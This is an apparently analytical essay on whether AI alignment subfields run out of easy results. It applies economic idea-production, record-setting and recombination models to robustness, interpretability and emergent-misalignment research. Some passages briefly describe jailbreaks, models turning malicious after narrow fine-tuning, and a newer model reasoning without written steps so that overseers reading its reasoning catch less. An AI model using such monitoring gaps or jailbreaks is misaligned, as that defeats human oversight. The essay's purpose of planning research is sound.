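# Do alignment research areas run out of easy results?

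## What fishing out means and why it matters for alignment research

AI alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend, and of finding out when they don't. Its subfields are lines of work that share a problem and methods. Most are young, so a subfield that people have worked in for three years already counts as established. Anyone about to join an established subfield, or to fund others who will, has to guess whether the earlier work made new results harder or easier to get. The early researchers may have taken the easy results, so that a newcomer will work longer for less. Or they may have left behind software, data and worked examples that let a newcomer do in a week what took them half a year.

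Short fellowships are one common way into alignment research. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) collected the projects offered at four of them (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). Garg treats each project as a bet on where the next researchers should train. How good a bet it is depends partly on whether each discovery makes the next one harder or easier, a question economists have long argued about for research in general.

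### Fishing out, shoulders and toes

Fishing out means that earlier discoveries make new ones harder to make, because researchers took the easiest first. The name comes from a comparison in *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), a survey of how economists model discovery. In a pond with only a hundred fish, each catch may make the next fish harder to find. Blackberry picking may be a closer comparison, because some berries are harder to reach than others and the first people to come by pick the easiest ones. An easy result here is one that a competent researcher could reach with little time and money, given what was known at the time. A result that is hard one year can be easy the next because somebody released a tool.

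Standing on shoulders is the opposite effect, in which earlier discoveries make new ones easier by supplying concepts, tools, data or examples. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the history of this debate, quotes the economist Paul Romer's comparison of two engineers with the same amount of education, one working today and one a century ago. Today's engineer gets more done because they can use the solutions to design problems found over the past hundred years.

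Stepping on toes happens when people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) describe two researchers who independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing. The duplication can also be deliberate, as when firms race for a patent. Either way, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they produce.

Fishing out and standing on shoulders usually operate together. In a crossword, people fill in the easy clues first, but every answer supplies letters for the hard ones. The models that Jones surveys use a single number for the balance between the two effects. Measuring how much researchers produce therefore shows only the combined effect, not how strong each one is. A subfield could have almost no easy results left and still be a good place to work if its tools had improved fast enough.

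People in this debate usually measure research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort, but they often confuse two versions of it. Progress can mean absolute steps (so many new results a year) or percentage growth (so many per cent more than last year's total). The essay on stagnation illustrates the difference with a company that has five salespeople, each selling $1 million a year. A year later it has ten, each still selling $1 million, and the company has kept up its growth rate of 100% a year. Each salesperson is as productive as before in absolute terms, but productivity measured as the growth rate divided by the number of salespeople has halved.

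That matters when interpreting the best-known result in this literature. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity had fallen sharply across industries, products and firms, but it examined what it takes to sustain percentage growth. Research productivity can also fall for reasons other than fishing out. *Are ideas being fished out?* (Klüppel and Knott) estimated that US firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock is larger, which is the opposite of what fishing out would cause.

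Absolute steps are the more natural count for someone choosing a subfield, but they don't settle the choice. A funder pays for counterfactual value, the difference a researcher makes compared with what others would have found without them. An easy result may have very little counterfactual value if somebody else would have reached it a month later.

### Alignment research and three of its subfields

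Alignment research mixes training, testing and argument. The *Alignment* page of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists its alignment team's methods and datasets for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with tests of whether they stay that way in a broad range of circumstances. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) instead distinguishes empirical research, which runs experiments towards a given aim; conceptual research, which works out what the aim should be and how to measure progress towards it; and direct work, which makes a particular system better behaved. Cotton-Barratt thinks designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of an empirical project and belongs more with the conceptual work. If so, these kinds of work need not run out of easy results at the same time. A subfield could use up its easy experiments while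 researchers still have much to work out about what to measure.

Three subfields have histories long or well-documented enough to examine closely.

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, and ways to make models withstand them. The classic example is a photograph altered too faintly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier name the wrong object. The chatbot equivalent is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial robustness is the oldest of the three areas, with work on modern neural networks going back to about 2013.

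Interpretability means trying to understand a model from its internal activity, not only from its answers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that for years the main aim of Anthropic's team was to break networks into parts that people can understand and to describe how those parts produce behaviour. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to interpret.

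Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on one narrow kind of bad example. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers first described the effect under this name in early 2025, so nearly all the work on it is recent enough to trace from the start.

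### Why a field and its subfields can differ

Whether alignment research is running out of easy results and whether interpretability is running out of them are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Suppose that every subfield yields ten easy results in its first year, five in its second, two in its third and none after that, and that researchers open one new subfield a year. From the third year on, the field as a whole produces seventeen easy results annually, for as long as new subfields keep coming. Someone looking at the total would see no decline at all. Someone who joins a subfield after three years would find nothing easy left in it. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out standing on shoulders altogether.)

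Several writers have described versions of this picture. According to the essay on stagnation, running out is "sometimes true in specific fields" but is a bad prediction for knowledge as a whole, except perhaps over very long periods. A reader replied that technologies follow overlapping S-curves, where returns on each one taper off and problems start when institutions keep funding the old one. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* includes a rough model in which general work in a field has diminishing returns, but the field also branches as it grows, creating more areas to work on.

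Computer science as a whole shows some evidence of this pattern. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) traced the rise and disappearance of ideas through 7.2 million papers published between 1990 and 2025. They found that each big breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of ideas in circulation, and that the number dropped below that ceiling late in each cycle. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and severe after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. They see an early downturn in the period since 2022 but consider the data too limited for a firm claim.

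An "idea" in this study is a noun that appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. This definition makes it possible to count millions of ideas, but a noun can drop out of abstracts because researchers renamed something or came to take it for granted, and its disappearance doesn't show how much effort the next result would take. The study supports the claim that topics boom and fade inside a growing field. It doesn't establish that they fade because the easy results are gone, and Lu and colleagues themselves attribute much of the fading to other causes.

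### Three things that imitate fishing out

Their explanation is that researchers crowd together. They argue that standard growth models treat difficulty as a property of the ideas still to be found and account for the research community only by its size. But ten thousand people who converge on one approach explore fewer directions than they would if they spread out. Of the roughly 919,000 topic changes among computer scientists in their data, 54% ended in AI. Crowding can lead two people to make the same discovery, and a field that abandons its other approaches may also lose the material for its next breakthrough.

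Alignment research has its own causes of crowding. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical essay from 2024, argues that selection favours people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to work on. That would send many newcomers to the same problems. AI systems that choose research projects add to the crowding. In *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) reports that a small set of instructions can keep AI research agents from duplicating one another's projects. Fantl ran about 5,300 such agents to find a wording that they would look up and follow. If a page of instructions can recover the output lost to duplication, then the easy results were still there. In practice, crowding eases when people spread out or leave, whereas a fished-out area stays short of easy results however few people work in it.

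A measure that stops tracking progress can give the same impression. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so research has to aim at proxies, which are measurable tasks that stand in for that goal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and instead uses benchmarks for particular failures, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks. In that project, Claude worked on ten categories of failure and found fixes that improved the target benchmarks in all ten. If a benchmark like these nears its maximum score, later researchers will add almost nothing to the score, even if they are making models safer in ways it doesn't cover. Scores can also keep rising after the useful work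 has run out.

Counting papers is not a reliable way to measure research productivity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of productivity and notes that they do not move together. It cites a finding that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by nearly 5%.

An area can also look fished out when researchers have redefined its problem as something harder. This is happening in interpretability and model monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers who rely on reading that reasoning may catch less than they used to. A team that gets worse results on the new model than its predecessors got on an old one may be just as productive, since it is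 working on a different problem under the old name. Researchers also change their aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of models for more immediately useful problems. Results from before and after such a change are hard to compare. One way to detect redefinition is to ask how hard it would be to meet the old standard today. If that has become easy while progress on the new standard is slow, earlier work did help later researchers.

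Crowding, a failing measure and a harder problem can all occur alongside real fishing out. A crowded subfield with a worn-out benchmark, for example, may also be short of easy results. So for any sign of decline, we have to check whether one of the three could have produced it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

We can use theory to work out what would follow if earlier results made later ones easier or harder to find, but not to determine which is the case in a given subfield. Statistical estimates exist for industry and for machine learning, where output is easier to measure than in alignment. For alignment itself, the evidence includes counts of researchers and papers, which are sensitive to crowding, and researchers' own judgements, which may reflect changing standards as much as changing difficulty. Experiments that alter people's access to earlier work, or how much they search, come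 closest to isolating a cause, but they have mostly been done outside alignment. The histories of robustness, interpretability and emergent misalignment provide detail that the other sources lack, but they are only three cases.

No one appears to have directly estimated fishing out for any alignment subfield. Doing so would require a yearly record of the effort behind each result and a measure of results that stayed consistent over time. The closest work is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes comparing at least thirty papers from four areas: robustness, mechanistic interpretability, red-teaming and safety evaluation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). It compares how the papers test their claims, for example whether they consider worst cases, but not how much effort the results took.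 So far it includes only a pilot of ten papers, coded by one person.

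## Theory: how earlier results change the cost of later ones

Since nobody has measured fishing out in an alignment subfield, we should first be exact about what there would be to measure. Economists relate new results to researchers and existing results through an equation they call an idea production function. The benchmark version goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who altered an earlier model to fit the history of industrialised economies:

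new results per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the number of results they can already draw on, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace changes when more people work at once, and φ (phi) describes how it changes as results accumulate.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the results. If λ is lower, the results less than double, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about AI speeding up technology in general, takes λ to be 0.75, so a hundred times the research effort produces only about thirty times the progress. The paper cites an argument that roughly half of this loss arises because the most able people went into research first, which makes each wave of recruits less productive on average. Output per researcher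 could therefore fall in a subfield that hires quickly, even if no two people did the same project.

When φ is below zero, each new result slows the next one, which is fishing out. At zero, fishing out and standing on shoulders cancel. Between 0 and 1, earlier results speed up later ones, but doubling the stock of results less than doubles the pace. At 1, the pace rises in proportion to the stock, as Paul Romer assumed in the 1990 model that Jones altered.

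Suppose a subfield starts with 100 results, finds new ones at a rate of ten a year, and keeps the same number of researchers for twenty years. Where it ends up depends on φ:

| φ | Results after 20 years | New results per year by then | Percentage growth per year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 224 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 0 | 300 | 10 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 739 | 74 | 10% |

### Harder to find, but not fished out

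These researchers' yearly output ends up below its starting level only when φ is −1. But percentage growth, which started at 10%, falls in every row except the last. With a fixed staff, it has to fall whenever φ is below 1, because it equals the yearly results divided by A, which is proportional to A to the power φ − 1.

Economists usually mean this when they write that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the phrase for any case in which doubling the level of technology less than doubles the pace of progress. That definition includes φ = 0.5, but in that row of the table the same people end up finding twice as many results a year as they did at the start, entirely because of earlier work.

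Economists have a reason to care more about whether φ is below 1 than whether it is below 0. In Romer's model, percentage growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should make growth accelerate indefinitely. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that this didn't happen in the twentieth century. With φ below 1, growth instead settles at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the research workforce. If λ is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, the stock of results grows by 4% a year when φ is 0.5 and by 1% when φ is −1. Growth is steady in both cases, but sustaining it takes ever more researchers. Economists can therefore explain the growth of a whole economy without knowing the sign of φ, but someone choosing a subfield needs to know it, because it determines whether their predecessors' work will make their own easier or harder.

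In practice, researchers join a subfield while its results accumulate, so both exponents act at once. Suppose A has doubled, L has quadrupled, and λ is 0.5. Four times the people produce only twice the output, so crowding alone halves results per researcher. If φ is −1, the larger stock halves them again, to 0.25 of the old level. If φ is 0.5, the larger stock multiplies them by 1.41, to 0.71 of the old level. In this second case, each person produces less than before even though earlier work made everybody's job easier. Percentage growth per researcher falls further, to 0.35 of its old level, because we divide the same output by a stock twice the size.

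Inferring the cause from the decline is much less reliable. Suppose we know only that L quadrupled, A doubled and output per researcher halved. The cause could be crowding alone (λ = 0.5, φ = 0), fishing out with no duplication (λ = 1, φ = −1), or severe crowding in a subfield where earlier results help a good deal (λ = 0.25, φ = 0.5), and all three would explain the decline equally well. To tell them apart, we would need a period when the number of researchers changed but the stock of results didn't, or vice versa.

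Even a good estimate of φ wouldn't explain why φ has that value, because φ only summarises whatever makes later results easier or harder to get. Quite different processes could produce the same value.

### A pool that runs down

In the simplest process, researchers draw from a finite list of results. In another invented example, the list has 20 easy results, each of which a researcher finds at a rate of 0.5 a year, and 100 hard ones, each found at a rate of 0.02 a year. At the start, one researcher makes discoveries at a rate of 20 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.02, or 12 a year.

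The chance that an easy result is still undiscovered after t researcher-years is e^(−0.5t). After four researcher-years, about 2.7 easy results and 92 hard ones remain, and the discovery rate has fallen to about 3.2 a year. Nearly four fifths of the results are still undiscovered, but most of these are hard ones, which take longer to find.

If a new tool then triples the rate at which researchers find hard results, the overall discovery rate rises to about 6.9 a year, more than double the previous rate but still well below 12. Whether the subfield looks depleted or booming to a newcomer will depend on whether they compare their experience with the founders' or with that of last year's newcomer. To bring the rate back to 12, the tool would have to help researchers find hard results nearly six times as fast.

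The tool's effect also wears off, and after another four researcher-years the rate is down to about 4.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about the photocopier, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers but sped them up only once. A series of better tools could speed up research repeatedly. Tadepalli mentions a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which AI picks apples up to a certain height, so each improvement in AI brings more fruit within reach.

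The pool also shows that φ is a rough summary. Fitting the equation to the pool without the tool gives a φ of about −1 from one researcher-year to four, −1.5 from four to ten, and −0.7 from ten to twenty. The last value is closer to zero because by then almost everything left is equally hard. An estimate from a subfield's first few years could therefore be much too high or much too low for the next few.

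Alignment work that goes down a list fits this account best. Once researchers had seen emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, they had a fairly short list of obvious questions to answer, such as whether other kinds of bad example cause it and whether it happens in other models, including smaller ones. Each question can be answered for the first time only once, and researchers answer the easy ones quickly. Cataloguing the jailbreaks that work on one chatbot is similar, except that there are new jailbreaks to find when the developer releases a new model.

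A field can also keep producing results by branching into new subfields, as alignment research does. Jones's 1998 paper reviews a family of growth models in which the number of product lines grows in proportion to the population, so the number of researchers per line stays constant as the economy grows. Those models set φ to 1 within each line. If φ is below 1 instead, percentage growth within every line falls towards zero, and long-run growth comes only from opening new lines.

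### Beating the record

In some kinds of research, a new result counts only if it is better than the best one so far. Kortum (1997) built a model on this idea in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. Each attempt in the model is a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible techniques, and an inventor gets a patent only if the draw is better than every earlier one.

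After n independent attempts, the next one is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all n + 1, so it sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution the results are drawn from. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) illustrates this with the weather. If temperatures were independent and the climate never changed, every day in the series would be equally likely to be the hottest.

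So the first attempt always sets a record, the tenth does so one time in ten, and the hundredth one time in a hundred. Adding up these chances gives an average of about 2.9 records from ten attempts, 5.2 from a hundred and 7.5 from a thousand. Kortum uses this to explain how patenting can stay flat while the research workforce grows. In the working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), the number of patents per year becomes constant if the amount of research keeps growing at a constant percentage rate.

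In this model, output per researcher falls because the standard has risen. The undiscovered techniques are as good as they ever were, and a single attempt is as likely as before to meet the standard of ten years ago. Fishing out would produce the same decline, but the cause here is closer to what happens when researchers redefine a problem as something harder.

The distribution does affect how much each record is worth. Kortum needs one with a heavy tail (a Pareto distribution), in which a new record is on average the same percentage better than the old one, however high the old one was. Benchmark scores can't behave like that for long, because they stop at 100%. If every attempt were equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, the best score would average 91 after ten attempts, 99 after a hundred and 99.9 after a thousand. New records would keep arriving, but less and less often, and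 they would soon be only slightly better than the old ones.

This account fits work that is judged by comparing scores. For example, a new defence against adversarial inputs attracts attention mainly if it holds up better than existing ones, and the same is true of a new sparse autoencoder design tested against older designs.

Kortum's model fits less well where people learn from one another's attempts. Kortum left such learning out of the 1994 version to keep it simple, and suggested adding it by letting successful research improve the distribution from which later researchers draw. Failed research could also improve it. If somebody publishes an attack that shows why ten defences broke, the eleventh team should have better odds than one in eleven.

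### New ingredients

Each new result can also add to what later researchers have to work with. *Recombinant growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats new ideas as rearrangements of old ones and compares research to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones.

Jones's 2022 paper shows that if a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Each new ingredient therefore doubles the number of recipes to try. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and eleven make 2,048.

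Most of these combinations will be no good. Jones repeats a story that when Romer presented calculations of this kind, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The main theme of Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* is that growth is ultimately limited by how well people can turn a mass of potential ideas into usable ones, not by how many they can generate.

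Jones then combines recipes with Kortum's draws by treating the quality of each recipe as a random draw from a distribution with a thin tail, such as the normal distribution, in which exceptionally good recipes are very rare. If the number of recipes tried grows by a steady percentage each year, quality cannot keep growing by a steady percentage. It can if the number of *ingredients* grows that way, because the number of recipes then grows far faster, which makes up for the falling odds that any one recipe sets a record.

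Researchers in this model evaluate every recipe that their ingredients allow, and thirty ingredients allow more than a billion. But a real subfield can test only a tiny fraction of that many, so how much it gains from new ingredients depends on how well people guess which combinations to try.

Tools, datasets and test models are the parts of alignment research that are easiest to combine into new projects. A sparse autoencoder, a model with emergent misalignment and a collection of jailbreak prompts are each useful alone, and each pair of them suggests a project. Adding a fourth item creates three more pairs, and adding a fifth creates another four. Some of those projects won't work, and often the only way to find out is to run them, so making experiments cheaper to run may help this kind of work more than another list of project ideas would.

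Earlier results also take time to learn. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* models innovation and predicts more specialisation and teamwork in fields where knowledge has grown deep. A newcomer to such a field may face a long apprenticeship before reaching its easy results, even if there are plenty of them. In the data, that would look like a low φ even though the field had not run out of easy results.

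One practical way to tell new ingredients from rising records is to count the attempts needed today to reach a standard that was impressive five years ago. The number should be about the same as it was then if researchers are only drawing from Kortum's fixed distribution, and lower if earlier work has supplied better ingredients. The comparison works poorly for conceptual research, which none of these accounts fits well. A new argument about what alignment should mean can make many old results irrelevant or open up a new set of easy questions, and the equation doesn't include either effect.

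### What recent models assume

Economists who model AI research have had to put numbers into this equation. Tadepalli asks whether AI could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. The model uses Jones's function, with the exponent φ written as 1 − β. Tadepalli attributes diminishing returns to the finite pool of ideas, since people can find each idea only once and AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

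Tadepalli estimates a ratio of growth rates rather than φ itself, because "the level of technology" has no natural unit. AI models' efficiency (how much work they do per unit of computing power on a fixed task) has grown by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, and research staff by about 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

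We can convert these returns, r, into φ = 1 − 1/r if we treat efficiency as A and ignore duplication (λ = 1). The central figure gives a φ of about 0.07, and the ends of the interval give −1.2 and 0.6. So even for AI research, where progress is much easier to measure than in alignment, the data are consistent with either serious fishing out or a good deal of help from earlier work.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a β of 2.4 for technology as a whole, which makes φ −1.4. The paper describes fishing out as a need for more and more effort to sustain "the same rate of progress". Since the rate in its equation is a percentage, that description would fit any φ below 1, so a φ of −1.4 is a much stronger assumption than the description implies.

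There is also a model specifically of safety research, and its results depend even more on its assumptions. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines an AI lab that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its AI models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, which lowers the risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI. Gan measures this stock by the protection it gives, so each increase of a fixed size halves the risk from every later AI model.

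How fast the stock grows depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety. Half of the learning at the usual share needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the share. Raising the share from the usual 5% to 100%, a twentyfold increase, therefore makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. The square root's exponent, 0.5, plays the role of λ.

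In Gan's main scenario, the speed of learning doesn't depend on how much safety knowledge already exists. If we count progress in halvings of risk, φ is 0, and the sixth halving takes as long as the first.

Assuming that each halving of the risk takes the same time amounts to assuming that φ is 1. Suppose we measure safety knowledge by the factor by which it divides the risk, which is 2 after one halving, 4 after two and 8 after three. Getting from 4 to 8 takes no longer than getting from 1 to 2, so the stock of knowledge grows at a pace proportional to its size. Romer made this assumption, but Jones gave it up for whole economies, and Tadepalli's model rules it out for AI research.

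Halving risk does take more computing power over time in Gan's scenario, though for another reason. Learning depends on safety's share of the lab's computing power rather than on the amount, and the lab's total quadruples every year. Halving risk therefore takes four times as much computing power as it would have a year earlier. This increase depends only on time, so it would be just as steep if nobody had discovered anything in the meantime.

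Gan derives the speed of learning from forecasters' judgements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI development runs at full speed through a critical period, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the second case as a twelve-month pause and calculates that, to explain the difference, a month of safety research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk.

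That calculation uses no data from actual safety research. Gan acknowledges that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates" and that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in terms of risk. Gan mentions an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that safety researchers can get much more done with current AI models than they could a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

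In one variation Gan tries, safety research triples in productivity as AI models grow more capable. In another, half of what researchers learned early on no longer applies to the most capable models. The best time for a year-long pause devoted to safety is at the start of the period without these changes, and about nine months in with both. Both variations tie the value of safety research to how capable the models are, but in neither does a halving become harder because researchers have already made the easy ones.

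Adding even mild fishing out could reverse one of Gan's main results. The scenario has a ceiling on monthly risk and a 30-month limit on the whole period. To get under the ceiling, the lab must halve the risk about 5.8 times. With all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the minimum is about 17 months, well within the limit. But if each halving took 25% longer than the one before, the minimum would be nearly 32 months, and no policy could meet both constraints. Nobody knows whether 25% is too high or too low, or whether later halvings would come faster instead.

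## Theory: what a later entrant adds

One more researcher may add little to a busy, productive subfield, because the people already there would find most of the results anyway. An entrant's counterfactual value can therefore be far below the average output per researcher. Even if we knew whether a subfield's results were getting easier or harder to find, we wouldn't know how much difference an entrant would make.

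To see how far, we can return to the invented pool of 20 easy results (rate 0.5 a year each) and 100 hard ones (0.02 a year each). Suppose everyone searches independently and in parallel, and only results found within three years count, perhaps because a new kind of AI model will arrive by then.

Let h be the rate at which one researcher finds a given result, L the number of researchers already there, and T the deadline in years. The incumbents all miss the result with probability e^(−hLT). With one more person searching, that probability drops to e^(−h(L+1)T). The entrant's addition is the difference:

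e^(−hLT) − e^(−h(L+1)T)

Multiplying by the number of results of each kind gives these additions:

| Researcher | Easy results added | Hard results added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.5 | 5.8 |
| Second | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Third | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Eleventh | almost 0 | 3.2 |

The second researcher adds less than half as much as the first, almost entirely because the first will probably find the easy results alone. After the third researcher, each adds only slightly less than the one before, since many hard results remain.

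Eleven researchers together find about 68 results in three years, or 6.2 each. The eleventh can therefore expect to find about six results, but adds only 3.2 to the subfield's total, because the other ten would have found the rest.

Without a deadline, the existing researchers would eventually find everything, so an entrant could only help them find results sooner. With an eleventh researcher, an easy result arrives about a week sooner on average, and a hard one about five and a half months sooner.

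### When a tool helps everybody

Suppose earlier work produced a tool that lets researchers find hard results three times as fast, raising h from 0.02 to 0.06. The eleventh researcher now expects to find 7.8 hard results personally instead of 4.4. But the ten incumbents also use the tool, and without the eleventh researcher they would now find 83% of the hard results by the deadline, up from 45%. The eleventh researcher's addition per hard result therefore falls from 0.032 to 0.027.

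An entrant adds most where h is near 1/(LT), which is about 0.03 a year here. The incumbents have roughly a 60% chance of finding such a result in time. They will probably find much easier results without the entrant, and the entrant will probably miss much harder ones. If h starts at 0.02 a year, a tool that speeds up the search by up to about 2.4 times increases what the eleventh researcher adds, and a more powerful tool reduces it. The standing-on-shoulders effect can therefore be strong in a subfield where another researcher would add little.

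L should also count AI agents if they do the same work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and states that its results may not carry over to open-ended research. If agents did the work of 90 extra researchers on measurable problems, the next person would add about 0.014 hard results on those problems, compared with 3.2 without the agents. The number they would add on open-ended problems might barely change.

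### What the pool leaves out

In the pool, an entrant does what everybody else does, but real entrants can choose what to work on. Suppose the incumbents divide their time equally between easy and hard results, while the eleventh researcher works only on hard ones and so finds them at twice their usual rate. The eleventh researcher would add 6.2 hard results, slightly more than the first did. Specialising also helps. If no incumbent has the background to find a particular hard result, L is effectively zero for that result, and the entrant adds 0.058 instead of 0.032.

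The entrant could also build the tool. If they spend their first year on it and the ten incumbents use it for the remaining two, the subfield gains about 30 hard results, even if the entrant finds none. An attempt with slightly more than a one-in-ten chance of success would be worth as much as three years of searching. This assumes nobody else would have built the same tool a few months later. Training people can multiply results in a similar way, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that an hour of it may enable many hours of direct work.

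Results also differ in importance. The eleventh researcher adds 15% as much as the first if every result counts equally, but 43% as much if a hard result is worth ten easy ones.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody else would do the work in the entrant's place, but often another applicant would. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to the MATS fellowship have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. If somebody turns down a MATS place, another applicant will probably take it, so their counterfactual value is the difference between their work and the next applicant's. The formula's assumption does fit a mentor who makes an extra place possible, because that place would not otherwise exist.

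### Logarithmic returns

Real problems have more than two levels of difficulty. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt considered areas whose problems range smoothly over several orders of magnitude in difficulty, and argued that total benefit in such areas tends to rise with the logarithm of the effort invested.

Suppose a subfield has ten problems that take about a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred. If the harder problems are no more or less valuable on average, each group yields the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before. Every tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds about the same benefit, and each doubling adds about as much as the previous doubling. The benefit of one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. In a subfield with 100 researcher-years behind it, the next year of work would be worth a tenth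 as much as in a comparable subfield with ten.

The argument doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose their problems. Cotton-Barratt gets roughly logarithmic returns whether they start with the problems that offer the best value for effort, start with the easiest, or know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel. In the last case returns fall somewhat more slowly, because effort concentrates on the problems still unsolved. In one example, an area has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the marginal return, but it falls only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems it falls by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the slower decline is mostly an artefact of fixing the number of problems, since in real fields the number of open questions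 tends to grow as people work on them.

We can check the rule against the pool by repeatedly doubling the team. Going from one researcher to two adds 9 results, and the next five doublings, up to 64 researchers, add 11, 17, 24, 24 and 13. Under a logarithmic rule, every doubling would add the same number. The rule fits tolerably in the middle but poorly at either end, which is also where Cotton-Barratt (2015) expects it to break down. Most alignment subfields are young, so they may still be in the early range where the rule is unreliable. The evidence in that paper, *The law of logarithmic returns*, comes from areas such as drug approvals, industrial experience curves and past research progress.

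People who compare causes often prefer neglected areas because of this rule. *Concave and convex altruism* shows that if progress is logarithmic, the marginal value of work on a problem is its scale times its tractability, divided by the total effort so far. The essay also warns that this formula depends entirely on the assumption of logarithmic progress.

Even with diminishing returns, a small subfield isn't necessarily a good one to join, because informed people may have looked at it and gone elsewhere. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that the link between low funding and high marginal value weakens as other funders come to share your values. In the extreme case the link disappears, because funders who shared your values and knew as much as you do would already have moved their money until the next dollar did equal good everywhere. A lack of researchers is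 better evidence of an opportunity when you can explain why others have missed it.

### Crowding into hot areas

Researchers who choose their own subfield may not choose as those ideal funders would. The eleventh researcher in the pool expects to find 6.2 results. If they could instead work alone in another subfield and expect to find five, they might well prefer the crowded one, even though they add only 3.2 results there.

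*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models the gap between what researchers get and what they add. Its simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem have a probability of 1/2 of solving it between them. The first to solve a problem gets its whole value.

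If both researchers work on the valuable problem, each expects to gain half of 1/2 × 3, or 0.75. The second researcher would expect only 0.375 from the other problem, so they join the first. But joining raises the chance of a solution only from 3/8 to 1/2, which adds 0.375 in expected value. The other 0.375 that the second researcher expects is taken from the first researcher's expected gain.

With a single round, it makes no difference to society which problem the second researcher chooses, because they would add 0.375 on either one. With two rounds, society does better if the researchers work on different problems in the first round, because the valuable problem can still be worked on in the second if nobody has solved it. The expected value is then 2.55, compared with 2.50 if they start on the same problem. The researchers still choose the same problem, because neither considers what a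 good unsolved problem is worth to the other.

With many researchers and problems, people move between areas until the average return per person is the same in every active area. A planner would instead equalise what the last person to join each area adds. In this model, areas with high returns for effort, which include easy problems as well as valuable ones, therefore get too many people.

Crowding can deplete an area's easy results as well as make them seem depleted. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that competition uses up good problems too early and leaves a worse set of open problems than a planner would. A newcomer to such an area would find few easy results left, partly because of how researchers had distributed themselves.

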